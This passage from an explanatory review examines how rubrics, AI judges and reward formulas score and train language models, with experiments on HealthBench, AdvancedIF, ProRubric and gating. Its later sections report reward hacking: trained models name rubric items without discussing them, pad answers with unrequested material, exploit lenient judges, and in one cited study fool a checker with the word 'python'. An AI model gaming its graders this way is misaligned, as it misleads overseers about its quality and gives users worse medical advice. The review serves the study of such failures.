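|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.19 | 0.243 |
| o1 | 0.08 | 0.180 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.02 | 0.205 |

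Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained far more than chance could explain and moved ahead of o1, though the new gap between those two is small enough to be chance. (The Gemini comparison is weaker, because Google had withdrawn the version in the original test.)

On the standard benchmark, the new judge lowered o3's score from 0.60 to 0.505 but raised the score of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model, from 0.16 to 0.22, so it was not simply more lenient. A judge that makes more random mistakes would narrow the gap between good and bad models in this way, because it misses some of what good answers contain and credits bad answers with things they lack. A benchmark score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who the judge was, much as a hospital's pass rate for sepsis depends on who reads the records.

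### When physicians disagree

Using physicians as judges would not remove the uncertainty. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on the 34 consensus criteria. Each case was one criterion applied to one answer, usually judged by two physicians. The physicians judging the same case disagreed in 22.5 percent of the 29,511 cases.

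This is worse than it sounds, because 77 percent of the verdicts were "met." Two physicians who each chose "met" at random 77 percent of the time would disagree on only 35 percent of cases. The real physicians' agreement was a little more than a third of the way from chance to perfect. The criteria they judged were chosen because physicians strongly agreed that they matter. Criteria for a single conversation, such as naming a particular drug, may be easier to judge.

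Differences in physicians' strictness account for only 2.4 percent of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria account for 15.8 percent. Borgohain and Mariathas treat the remaining 81.8 percent mainly as physicians' inconsistency about particular cases. But it also includes real differences in quality between answers, since some meet a criterion and others don't.

A rough calculation separates disagreement between physicians from differences between answers. If two physicians disagree on 22 percent of cases, the variance of verdicts within a case is half that, or 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so about 60 percent of it comes from disagreement over the same case. Subtracting the 2.4 percent for strictness leaves about 58 of the 81.8 points as disagreement. The other 23 or so reflect differences between answers that physicians can agree about.

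The disagreement is hard to trace to a cause. The choice of criterion explains only 3.6 to 6.9 percent of it. Removing the verdicts of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points, and no two medical specialties differed significantly.

Missing information had a clearer effect. A separate panel of physicians had labeled many of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Graders disagreed on 28.0 percent of cases when the conversation lacked context or used ambiguous wording, compared with 13.4 percent when medicine had no clear answer and 13.2 percent when there was no uncertainty. Perhaps physicians agree that an answer should admit when evidence is unclear, but disagree on how much it should assume about a patient who has left out important facts. Better-written conversations might reduce disagreement, although these labels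 explain only 3.4 percent of it.

Much of this disagreement averages out over a whole benchmark. Suppose one physician grades each answer on ten equally weighted criteria, with independent errors and a variance of 0.11 per verdict. The score for a single answer then has a standard error of about 10 points, but the standard error of the average over 5,000 conversations is only 0.15 points. HealthBench can therefore compare two models with some precision even if its grade for any one answer is rough. However, adding more conversations does not reduce a consistent bias in the judge.

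### How equal weights become unequal

A judge can also make a criterion count for more or less than the weight physicians chose for it. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define a criterion's reward gain as the judge's average score for answers that meet it minus its average score for answers that don't. With K equally weighted criteria, meeting criterion k raises an answer's expected total by Δₖ ÷ K, where Δₖ is the criterion's gain. If the weights differ, criterion k's influence is proportional to wₖΔₖ, where wₖ is its weight.

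With yes-or-no verdicts, the gain is the judge's rate of marking a criterion "met" when the answer meets it, minus its rate when the answer doesn't. Suppose a judge marks "met" for 95 percent of answers that give an emergency number and 5 percent of those that don't. The gain is 0.90. For a criterion about showing empathy, the rates might be 80 and 50 percent, a gain of 0.30. The emergency-number criterion then has three times the influence of the empathy criterion, even if a physician gave them equal points.

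Fan and colleagues mostly used a continuous score, the log probability that the judge gives to "yes" minus the log probability that it gives to "no." With a small judge model, Mistral-7B, the gain averaged 22, with a standard deviation of about 9. They estimated gains from small groups of answers, so some of that spread is probably due to chance.

To see how unequal gains affect rankings, they split the difference between two answers' scores into three parts:

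Rᵢ − Rⱼ = B + G + E.

B is what the difference would be if every criterion had the average gain, so it depends only on how many more criteria answer i meets than answer j. G is the effect of unequal gains. E is the remaining noise in the judge's scores. Suppose three criteria have gains of 10, 10 and 30. Answer i meets the first two, and answer j meets only the third. With no noise, i scores 20 ÷ 3 ≈ 6.7 and j scores 30 ÷ 3 = 10. B is +5.6 and G is −8.9, so j scores 3.3 higher even though it meets fewer criteria.

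Rescaling the scores so that every criterion has the same gain did not reliably improve the rankings. Fan and colleagues tried this using the correct labels, which a developer would not normally have. The share of groups of answers that the judge put in entirely the right order fell from 75.3 to 70.3 percent on one dataset and from 14.9 to 12.4 percent on another. Rescaling divides each score by the criterion's gain, so it magnifies the noise most where the judge's scores barely differ between met and unmet criteria. With yes-or-no verdicts, the share fell slightly on the first dataset and rose slightly on the second.

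Limiting extreme scores worked better, raising the first figure to 77.2 percent and the second to 16.1 percent. Replacing the judge with a stronger model, Qwen3.6-27B, raised them much more, to 84.9 and 37.0 percent, without any change to the formula.

The benchmark's own importance weights improved the rankings in four of ten comparisons, worsened them in four and made no difference in two. Fan and colleagues' test can't support their conclusion that such weights are unreliable, because they defined the correct order by the number of criteria each answer meets. If the weights rightly ranked an answer that meets one serious criterion above an answer that meets two trivial ones, the test would count that as an error.

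Yes-or-no verdicts recovered the full ranking of answers poorly, partly because they produce many ties. With the stronger judge, though, they found the best answer in a group 95.0 percent of the time, compared with 96.2 percent for continuous scores, so a developer who only wants the best answer loses little by using them.

### Every criterion or nothing

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids weights by using all-or-none scoring. It tests how well models follow instructions, using 1,645 prompts that experts wrote with up to 20 criteria each. Of the models tested, GPT-5 had the highest average pass rate, at 77.9 percent. The last column of the table estimates how often GPT-5 met a single criterion, assuming that failures are independent and every rubric has the average number of criteria.

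| Where the instructions appear | Prompts | Average number of criteria | Prompts passed | Estimated rate per criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In one message | 402 | 7.4 | 86.9% | 98.1% |
| Earlier in a conversation | 736 | 6.1 | 73.9% | 95.1% |
| In a developer's standing instructions | 507 | 9.8 | 72.8% | 96.8% |

GPT-5 passed the smallest share of prompts when the instructions came from a developer, but the estimates suggest that it was more likely to fail an individual instruction from earlier in a conversation. Developers' instructions have longer rubrics, which lower the pass rate, just as extra steps in care do for patients in septic shock. The experts kept only prompts that a model had already failed, so the rates describe hard cases rather than everyday use.

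The all-or-none rule suits AdvancedIF better than it would suit HealthBench. Every AdvancedIF criterion comes from something the user or developer asked for, so a model cannot make up for a missed instruction by adding material nobody requested. The average AdvancedIF rubric is also close in length to the four to eight criteria that Nolan and Berwick recommended. HealthBench rubrics are often longer, and physicians disagree about many of the verdicts. If two physicians disagree on 22.5 percent of verdicts, and their disagreements are independent across criteria, they will agree on all the criteria in a ten-criterion rubric for only 8 percent of answers.

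AdvancedIF also depends on the model that grades its answers, o3-mini, whose verdicts matched human labels with an F1 score of 0.723, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the recorded failures are probably grading errors by o3-mini. Even so, He and colleagues used the same pass-or-fail rule as the reward when they trained a model of their own.

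## Training experiments that change how criteria are combined

He and colleagues trained Llama 4 Maverick, a large model from Meta, with each of three rewards: all-or-none, fractional (the share of criteria met) and a hybrid that averaged the two. The table shows the percentage of AdvancedIF prompts the model passed after training, grouped by where the instructions appeared.

| Reward | One message | Earlier in a conversation | Developer's instructions | Published average |
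|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-none | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Hybrid | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |
| Fractional | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |

The all-or-none reward did best on average, likely in part because it exactly matched AdvancedIF's all-or-none scoring, as He and colleagues mention. They also suggest that the judge's mistakes on single criteria add noise to the fractional reward. This second explanation is less convincing, because one wrong verdict changes a fraction slightly but can change an all-or-none reward from 1 to 0.

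The results by category are also less clear than the averages. The hybrid's three results average 52.8, not the published 55.7, so it probably came last. The fractional reward did best by 8 points on instructions from earlier in a conversation, but on single messages it left the model 11 points worse than before training. If prompts are weighted equally instead of categories, the all-or-none reward scores 57.3 and the fractional one 55.3. Chance could produce a gap that small, and He and colleagues report only one result for each reward.

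The training rubrics also included two extra criteria, one against odd additions such as self-praise and one against answers that stop mid-sentence. An answer that fails either one gets no reward under all-or-none scoring, but under fractional scoring, failing one of ten criteria loses only a tenth of the reward. This may explain part of the difference.

### Higher coverage, worse advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares aggregation rules in medicine. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, open models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and repeated each main experiment three times. They scored the trained models on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria, which resemble the training criteria. Appropriateness is the score on HealthBench's consensus criteria, which the researchers kept out of training. One consensus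 criterion is whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

The study compares the usual weighted sum with three alternatives. In the first, an AI model sorts the criteria into two to five all-or-none groups without changing their wording. In the second, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one score from 1 to 10. The third, the researchers' own method, ProRubric, uses the same groups but rewrites each as a short paragraph. Each paragraph ends with a failure clause, which names a fault that cancels the group's points whatever else the answer contains.

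For the car accident question, ProRubric turns the 32 criteria into four groups: recognizing the emergency (59 points), possible causes (118), tests to expect (36) and clear communication (20). An answer earns no points for the first group if it presents the situation as non-urgent. The table gives the results for the 4B model.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length in characters |
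|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points but cut appropriateness by more than half. A developer who looked only at coverage would have thought the training had worked. Grouping the same criteria recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of lost appropriateness, and ProRubric recovered 10.8, both with slightly higher coverage. The 8B model followed the same pattern, with appropriateness falling from 62.5 to 29.5 under the weighted sum, to about 41 with grouping, to 45.8 with ProRubric and to 47.6 with the holistic score.

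Even so, every one of these rewards substantially lowered the model's appropriateness score. The researchers describe ProRubric's result as a trade-off, since the untrained model's cautious answers leave out most of what the rubrics require. But the 4B model lost 17.3 points of appropriateness and gained only 8.4 points of coverage. A developer who cared mainly about appropriate advice would have done better to use the untrained model.

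Much of the decline came early. When the researchers repeated the training and tested the models every 50 steps, the weighted-sum model's appropriateness score fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps. The ProRubric model scored 50.3 at step 50 and 35.3 at the end of training.

### What each reward pays for

The researchers also measured the incentives before any training. They took the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions, made one type of edit at a time, and had the training judge rescore them. The table shows how much each edit changed the reward on a 100-point scale.

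| Edit | Weighted sum | Grouped | Holistic | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a rubric item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, an answer that drops its most important advice and names one more item scores higher than the original. Grouping removes the reward for naming an item, as expected from the earlier derivation, in which meeting a criterion is rewarded only when the answer is likely to meet the rest of its group. Grouping does less to discourage the needless test, because no criterion mentions it. ProRubric's failure clauses and the holistic score both penalize the test more than grouping does.

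No rule strongly protected the most important advice. Deleting it lowered the score by at most 2.2 points, about twice the effect of harmless rewording. This is probably because the untrained model's answers already failed most of the groups and had little credit to lose. A conjunctive group protects a critical criterion only when the answer meets the group's other criteria.

The edits described so far are all small. Adding correct, relevant material that nobody had asked for raised the weighted sum by 22.7 points, three times as much as naming an item did. ProRubric also rewards such material, because it still adds up points across groups. On 35 medical questions where the researchers could compare large additions of similar size, appending the material raised the weighted sum by 41 points and ProRubric's reward by 49. This helps explain why the ProRubric model's answers were still more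 than three times as long as the untrained model's.

### Length, weights and a penalty for change

Length may explain part of the weighted-sum model's problem with appropriateness, since its answers were almost four times as long as before training. Halving its response limit made its answers 42 percent shorter, but appropriateness barely changed, at 27.1. These answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the test does not rule out length as part of the problem.

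Changing the weights did not help either. The researchers tripled the weights of critical criteria, removed the points for formatting and duplicates, and gave negative weights to criteria that rewarded needless tests. With these changes, appropriateness was 25.3. If the criteria originally had roughly equal weights, the critical ones now made up almost 40 percent of the total, so the model could still earn most of its points from the others.

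Other studies also found little benefit from adjusting weights. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to act safely, compares weights that the judge chose for each task with one fixed set. The fixed set produced safety scores 0.1 to 3.0 points higher across three models, with little difference in usefulness. In an experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, a model trained without importance labels scored 38.8 percent on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, and one trained with the labels scored 37.2 percent. None of these experiments used a weight so large that failing one criterion would outweigh everything else.

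A KL penalty limits how far training can change a model by penalizing it as its choice of words moves away from the original model's. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. The table shows appropriateness, then coverage, at several penalty strengths.

| Strength | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.0 / 32.1 | 36.8 / 35.0 |
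| 0.005 | 25.8 / 28.8 | 36.9 / 30.2 |
| 0.01 | 27.9 / 27.7 | 48.0 / 30.5 |
| 0.04 | 49.3 / 28.4 | 53.6 / 28.4 |

The researchers conclude that the penalty restores appropriateness only by stopping the model from learning. This fairly describes the weighted sum, but ProRubric with a penalty strength of 0.01 looks like a useful compromise. It kept nearly half the gain in coverage and lost 6.1 points of appropriateness instead of 17.3.

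Two other experiments suggest that the aggregation rule doesn't fully explain the weighted-sum model's lower appropriateness score. In one, the researchers added a criterion to every rubric requiring the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. In a rubric with four ProRubric groups, this criterion carried a fifth of the total weight. Adding it raised the weighted-sum model's appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as grouping did, and ProRubric's from 36.8 to 43.1. Coverage didn't fall for either model.

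The researchers do not count this criterion as part of ProRubric because it is nearly the same as the held-out criteria. But the result gives some support to Mahmoud and colleagues, who saw a similar reversal and attributed it to rubrics that omit important faults. The criterion mainly discourages padding. The training judge marked it unmet for 54 percent of the untrained model's answers, 82 percent after the researchers added rubric terms, and only 57 percent after they deleted the key sentence.

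In the other experiment, the model learned by imitating answers that came with the training data, each of which had scored highest of six on a rubric. Its appropriateness rose to 66.3, well above the untrained model's, and its coverage was about the same as ProRubric's. So the rubrics were useful for picking out good answers, even though a reward built from similar rubrics did harm. Part of the gain may come from imitating better writing, since the answers were not the model's own. Outside medicine, the 8B model trained by imitation lost 12 points on GPQA-Diamond, a difficult science test on which the weighted-sum model gained about 7.

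### Letting the judge combine the criteria

Gunjal and colleagues call the weighted sum explicit aggregation and the single holistic score implicit aggregation. For the explicit version, they weighted essential criteria 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and criteria about avoiding common mistakes 0.9. For the implicit version, the judge read the answer with the full list of criteria and their importance labels, then rated the answer from 1 to 10. They converted this rating to a reward between 0 and 1.

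Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall in Gunjal and colleagues' medical and science experiments. They say fixed sums offer more control but can be brittle. Their medical test used HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria, so by itself it is better evidence about coverage than about appropriateness. In the ProRubric experiments, the holistic score was better than the weighted sum on both.

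The rubric still matters when the judge combines the criteria. In another of Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on holistic ratings without a rubric scored 23.9 percent on HealthBench conversations. A model trained with AI-written rubrics based on reference answers scored 35.9 percent, and one trained with human-written rubrics scored 34.8 percent.

The disadvantage is that nobody can see how the judge weighs the criteria. With an explicit sum, a developer can calculate how many points an answer loses for a missed warning. With a single rating of 7 out of 10, the developer can't tell whether the judge detected the omission or how much it affected the rating. CMS's old star ratings had a similar problem, since hospitals could not predict the weights that the statistical model would produce.

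In medicine, the simple holistic score did as well as ProRubric, which needs another model to sort and rewrite every rubric. All-or-none scoring does not seem essential either. A version of ProRubric that scored each group from 0 to 3 reached 36.3 on appropriateness and 35.1 on coverage, almost the same as the pass-or-fail version. Neither alternative awards points for a criterion by itself, so the experiments are stronger evidence against scoring each criterion separately than for all-or-none scoring.

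### Other judges and other subjects

An AI judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored both appropriateness and coverage. On HealthBench cases that physicians had also judged, its agreement with them was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. It did worse on criteria about whether a response is suitably detailed or simple (0.45 against 0.57), which matter here because the trained answers were so long.

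Two other models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna and Doubao-lite, also judged appropriateness. Doubao-lite belongs to the same family as the judge that provided the training reward.

| Reward | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna | Doubao-lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.1 | 33.7 | 78.0 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 14.4 | 69.8 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 22.4 | 73.9 |
| One holistic score | 36.7 | 21.6 | 77.8 |
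| ProRubric | 36.8 | 20.3 | 75.9 |

All three judges scored the weighted sum lowest, but their scores differ on which alternative is best. Doubao-lite's scores showed much less damage than the others' and put the holistic method almost level with the untrained model. A developer who tested a model with a judge closely related to the one used in training could easily underestimate the harm.

Two of the judges also compared pairs of answers without seeing any rubric. Among pairs with a clear winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answer to the weighted-sum model's 66 percent of the time, and GPT-5.6-luna did so 94 percent of the time. They preferred the untrained model's answer to the ProRubric model's 33 and 80 percent of the time, respectively, so they disagree about whether ProRubric training made the medical answers better or worse overall.

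Results also varied by subject. The researchers trained separate models for four subjects and scored them all on the same four general criteria, such as whether an answer addresses the main request first and avoids repetition. The table gives the change from the untrained 4B model.

| Subject | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
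| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

A weighted sum is therefore not always harmful. Naming an item earned the most reward in medicine, where an answer can often meet a criterion just by mentioning something. It earned no detectable reward in science, where a criterion may require a derivation. The science model's answers still became less appropriate, because unrequested detail raised the reward. But the science rubrics averaged only 7.5 criteria per question, compared with 27 to 32 in the other subjects, so the study cannot separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric's length and style.

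Simple grouping and the holistic score recovered at most 3.2 points in science, while ProRubric recovered 7.5. The weighted sum did slightly better than ProRubric on ResearchQA, a test that rewards broad coverage of scholarly topics. Giving credit for each additional item is less of a problem when a user wants an exhaustive list.

### When every answer scores the same

Strict rules can leave a model with too little to learn from. Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimization, the method described earlier that compares several answers to the same question. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics*, give the usual formula:

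advantage = (answer's reward − group's average reward) ÷ group's standard deviation.

Training favors an answer more when its advantage is larger. Suppose one of eight answers earns 1 and the others earn 0. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the successful answer has an advantage of 2.65 and the others each have an advantage of −0.38. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. A reward that is zero for nearly every answer is called sparse.

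This happened often when ProRubric merged each rubric into a single pass-or-fail group. In 63 to 66 percent of the sets of eight answers, all eight got the same reward, which is the rate to expect if each answer had about a 5 percent chance of passing. Appropriateness was no worse than with several groups, at 36.9, but coverage was lower, at 33.5, perhaps because the model had fewer useful comparisons to learn from.

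Bi and colleagues compared a sparse reward, based only on the final answer, with a rubric reward that gives partial credit. They trained on questions from many subjects and tested the models mainly on mathematics and science. Most sets of answers under the sparse reward gave the model little or nothing to learn from. The rubric reward raised the average test score modestly, from 52.3 to 53.7 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 42.9 to 43.6 for a 3-billion-parameter model.

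Their reward gives full marks to an answer that meets every factual criterion, even if its reasoning differs from the rubric's. Credit for reasoning steps counts only when the answer gets a fact wrong. When none of the model's answers to a question is perfect, they show the model the criteria its best answer failed, have it rewrite that answer, and add the new version to the group. This raised the larger model's average to 55.8.

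Finer scores reduce ties, but because the formula divides by the standard deviation, it can turn tiny differences into large advantages. If four answers score 0.70 and four score 0.72, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if they had scored 0 and 1. Under a weighted sum, one trivial criterion or one mistake by the judge can decide which answers the model learns from. Bi and colleagues left the division out of their training to avoid bias.

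Fan and colleagues had improved their rankings by limiting extreme scores. When they used the limited scores as a training reward, they got the best result on a writing benchmark among the methods they compared.

### Gates and prerequisites

A gate allows partial credit on most criteria while preventing compensation for the essential ones. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, used gates to train a model that answers questions about images. Their reward is

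r = g × f × Σwⱼsⱼ,

where sⱼ is the answer's score on criterion j, from 0 to 1, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. The gate g is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more score at least 0.5 but less than 1. Otherwise it is 1. A second gate, f, is 0 if the answer repeats itself endlessly or mixes languages. Yu and colleagues added the first gate because good work on additional criteria could otherwise make up for an essential failure.

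They compared this reward with one that checks only the final answer, using three sets of training questions. The new reward raised the average score on 15 benchmarks from 76.4 to 77.7 with the first set, from 76.4 to 78.1 with the second and from 77.4 to 78.2 with the third. But the two rewards differed in several ways besides the gate, so these results do not isolate its effect.

Whether an answer passes the gate also depends partly on the other answers' scores, because Yu and colleagues first stretch each criterion's scores to separate similar answers. If all the answers score above a set threshold, the lowest score becomes 0.5 and the highest becomes 1. For example, if scores on two essential criteria range from 0.91 to 0.99, an answer with 0.91 on both drops to 0.5 on both and earns no reward. CMS's limit on star ratings for the least safe quarter of hospitals has a similar weakness,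 because it can hold down a hospital that performs well if its peers perform better.

The conditions of this experiment suited a gate. The rubrics had only about three criteria per question, and ordinary programs checked around 60 percent of the criteria after a model had extracted the relevant value from the answer. The judge reached 95 percent accuracy on individual criteria. Yu and colleagues also removed questions that were already too easy, keeping only those for which at least one of eight trial answers earned no credit on an essential criterion.

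Gates did worse in an experiment that Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*. They worry that an answer can earn credit for one criterion after failing another that the first depends on. For example, an answer should earn less for its use of evidence if its facts are wrong. Penalties can have the same problem, since leaving out a warning about medical uncertainty matters mainly when the answer gives medical advice.

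Lv and colleagues mapped these dependencies for each rubric and reduced the credit for a criterion when the answer seemed to fail its prerequisite. With one prerequisite, the adjusted score is

p × (q + (1 − q) × λ),

where p is the judge's score for the criterion, q is the score for its prerequisite, and λ is the share of credit that remains if the prerequisite fails. They set λ to 0.6 for weak dependencies, 0.2 for strong ones, and 0 for criteria that apply only under a certain condition. If p is 0.9, q is 0.3 and the dependency is strong, the adjusted score is about 0.40. A weighted sum would use the full 0.9, and a hard gate would give 0.

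They trained two models and averaged their scores on medical, writing and legal benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gates | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Reduced credit | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Hard gates did worse than no gates. Lv and colleagues attribute this to judging errors, which can make a gate cancel credit that an answer deserves. On 300 human-labeled cases, hard gates kept 23 percent of the credit for criteria whose prerequisites the answer had met, while reduced credit kept 65 percent. The average medical rubric had 11.5 criteria and 10.9 dependencies, so one wrong verdict could cancel credit for several other criteria. A gate on one or two essential criteria would cancel deserved credit much less often, but the experiment does not test that design.

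More than half of the improvement came from stating prerequisites explicitly, which a rubric writer can do by hand. When Lv and colleagues wrote each prerequisite into the wording of the criterion that depended on it and kept the weighted sum, the average across both models rose from 66.5 to 70.2. Reduced credit raised it to 73.3.

These benchmark scores resemble coverage more than appropriateness on held-out criteria, and the ProRubric experiments show that one can rise while the other falls. Lv and colleagues also asked people to compare 250 pairs of answers without knowing which reward had produced each one. The raters preferred the answers produced with reduced credit to those produced with the weighted sum in 73 percent of the pairs that weren't ties. But they judged how well the answers fit the rubric, not whether the medical or legal content was correct.

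## How trained models exploit criteria and judges

A model's reward can rise in two ways without its answers improving. The judge may credit criteria that the answers don't meet, or the answers may meet more criteria while getting worse in ways that no criterion covers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured the two separately.

Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was trained on medical and science questions, with a weighted sum over machine-written rubrics as the reward. One judge graded the answers to produce that reward. A panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers on the same criteria, but its grades never affected training. Since the rubrics and the formula were identical, any gap between the two scores comes from the judges.

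### How often judges are wrong

Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate judges with the panel's majority vote on the untrained model's answers to 2,000 questions. The table gives each kind of error as a share of all verdicts.

| Judge | Medicine: wrongly credited | Medicine: wrongly failed | Science: wrongly credited | Science: wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
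| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

These figures understate the problem for training, because a model learns from the credits it receives. The researchers chose GPT-4o-mini as their weak training judge and GPT-OSS-120B as their strong one. The untrained model met only about 29 percent of the medical criteria. At that rate, nearly a third of the credits GPT-4o-mini gives are wrong, compared with about one in six of GPT-OSS-120B's.

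The panel makes mistakes too. On a separate set of answers graded by medical and science experts, its members scored 79 to 81 for agreement with the experts, where 100 is perfect. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80 and GPT-4o-mini about 75. The panel's members may also make many of the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) cites evidence that the errors of nine frontier judges overlap so much that the nine amount to about two independent votes.

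### Wrong credits during training

To find out what the model was learning, Mahmoud and colleagues tested it every 25 training steps on 300 questions in each field. At each test, they listed the criteria that the training judge credited but had not credited at the previous test. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. If the judge newly credits 200 equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects 78, the rate is 39 percent.

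| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

These figures are conservative because the unanimity rule excludes any credit that only two panel members reject. But an inconsistent judge will produce some new credits by chance even if the model has learned nothing. The rise under the weak judge is therefore better evidence of reward hacking than the starting level. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise of about 25 points in medicine, so greater ability did not prevent it.

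Results were similar on HealthBench, which was not used in training. The untrained model scored 0.214. Training with the weak judge raised the score to a peak of 0.293 after 200 steps, but it fell to 0.277 by step 450 while the training reward was still rising. Training with the strong judge raised the score to 0.319, and it stayed near that level.

A few points of accuracy on a fixed set of answers made a large difference in training. Gupta and Joshi's review of 58 studies, many on mathematics and programming, suggests why. They conclude that the pattern of a judge's errors matters more than how often the judge errs. A model can learn to repeat whatever fools the judge, which is not possible when the errors are random. In one study they cite, a model's score on a mathematics test rose from 5 to 72 percent even though the researchers had reversed the rewards for 40 percent of the questions.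 With correct rewards, it reached 76 percent. In another, training with a checker that the word "python" could fool reduced accuracy to 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under a correct checker.

### Credit for part of a criterion

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrong credits from the four training runs and had AI models sort them by cause. The table shows the share for each cause, with an invented example.

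| Type of error | Share | The criterion requires | The answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One part missing | 32.9% | Calling an ambulance and not driving | says to call an ambulance |
| Too few items | 3.1% | At least three warning signs | lists two |
| Content inferred | 17.9% | Asking where the patient lives | notes that guidelines vary by country |
| Support missing | 16.6% | Avoiding ibuprofen because of kidney disease | says to avoid ibuprofen |
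| Related idea accepted | 8.3% | An X-ray of the neck | suggests a physical examination of the neck |
| Topic matched | 21.1% | Plasma rising more than red cells in pregnancy | says that blood changes in pregnancy |

The top two rows cover compound criteria, which ask for several things at once, and make up 36 percent of the wrong credits. The row on missing support is similar, because the answer makes the required claim without the required reason. Together, these three rows account for more than half of the wrong credits.

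The judges' instructions already said to credit a criterion only if the answer met every part of it, so a reminder is not enough. Splitting the criterion is more promising, so that calling an ambulance and not driving each get a verdict. But the study does not report what share of all criteria were compound, so it cannot show that judges err more often on compound criteria than on simple ones. Under a weighted sum, splitting also lets an answer earn points for half of the advice. If the halves are useful only together, a program can withhold the points until the judge has credited both. ProRubric instead asks the judge for a single verdict on a whole group of requirements, which risks the error that was most common here.

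The weak judge gave credit wrongly about seven times as many times as the strong one, but the types of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions. A better judge makes fewer of these mistakes but can still make every type.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested more directly whether judges detect missing content. GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 answers that had each earned credit for a particular criterion during training, deleting everything that met the criterion but leaving general remarks in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-mini 70 percent. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted irrelevant general remarks, those rates were 93 and 95 percent. Some of the original credits were probably undeserved, so those answers had no relevant content to delete. Even so, GPT-4o-mini's rate was only 11 points lower when the required content was deleted than when filler was.

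### Better by the rubric, worse without it

Accurate verdicts do not guarantee better answers. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the untrained model's medical answers with those of the model trained under the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent when it did not. The table shows the panel's average ratings without rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

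| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The same three models made both comparisons, so a difference in the graders' ability cannot explain the reversal. A stronger training judge reduced the damage. By GPT-5.4's ratings, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points under the weak judge and 0.95 under the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points under the weak judge and 0.31 under the strong one.

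However, the graders without rubrics had instructions that favored the untrained model's style. They had to rate conciseness and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This may have enlarged the overall gap, but it does not explain why the graders found more factual errors. The size of the decline is uncertain because no physicians made the comparison.

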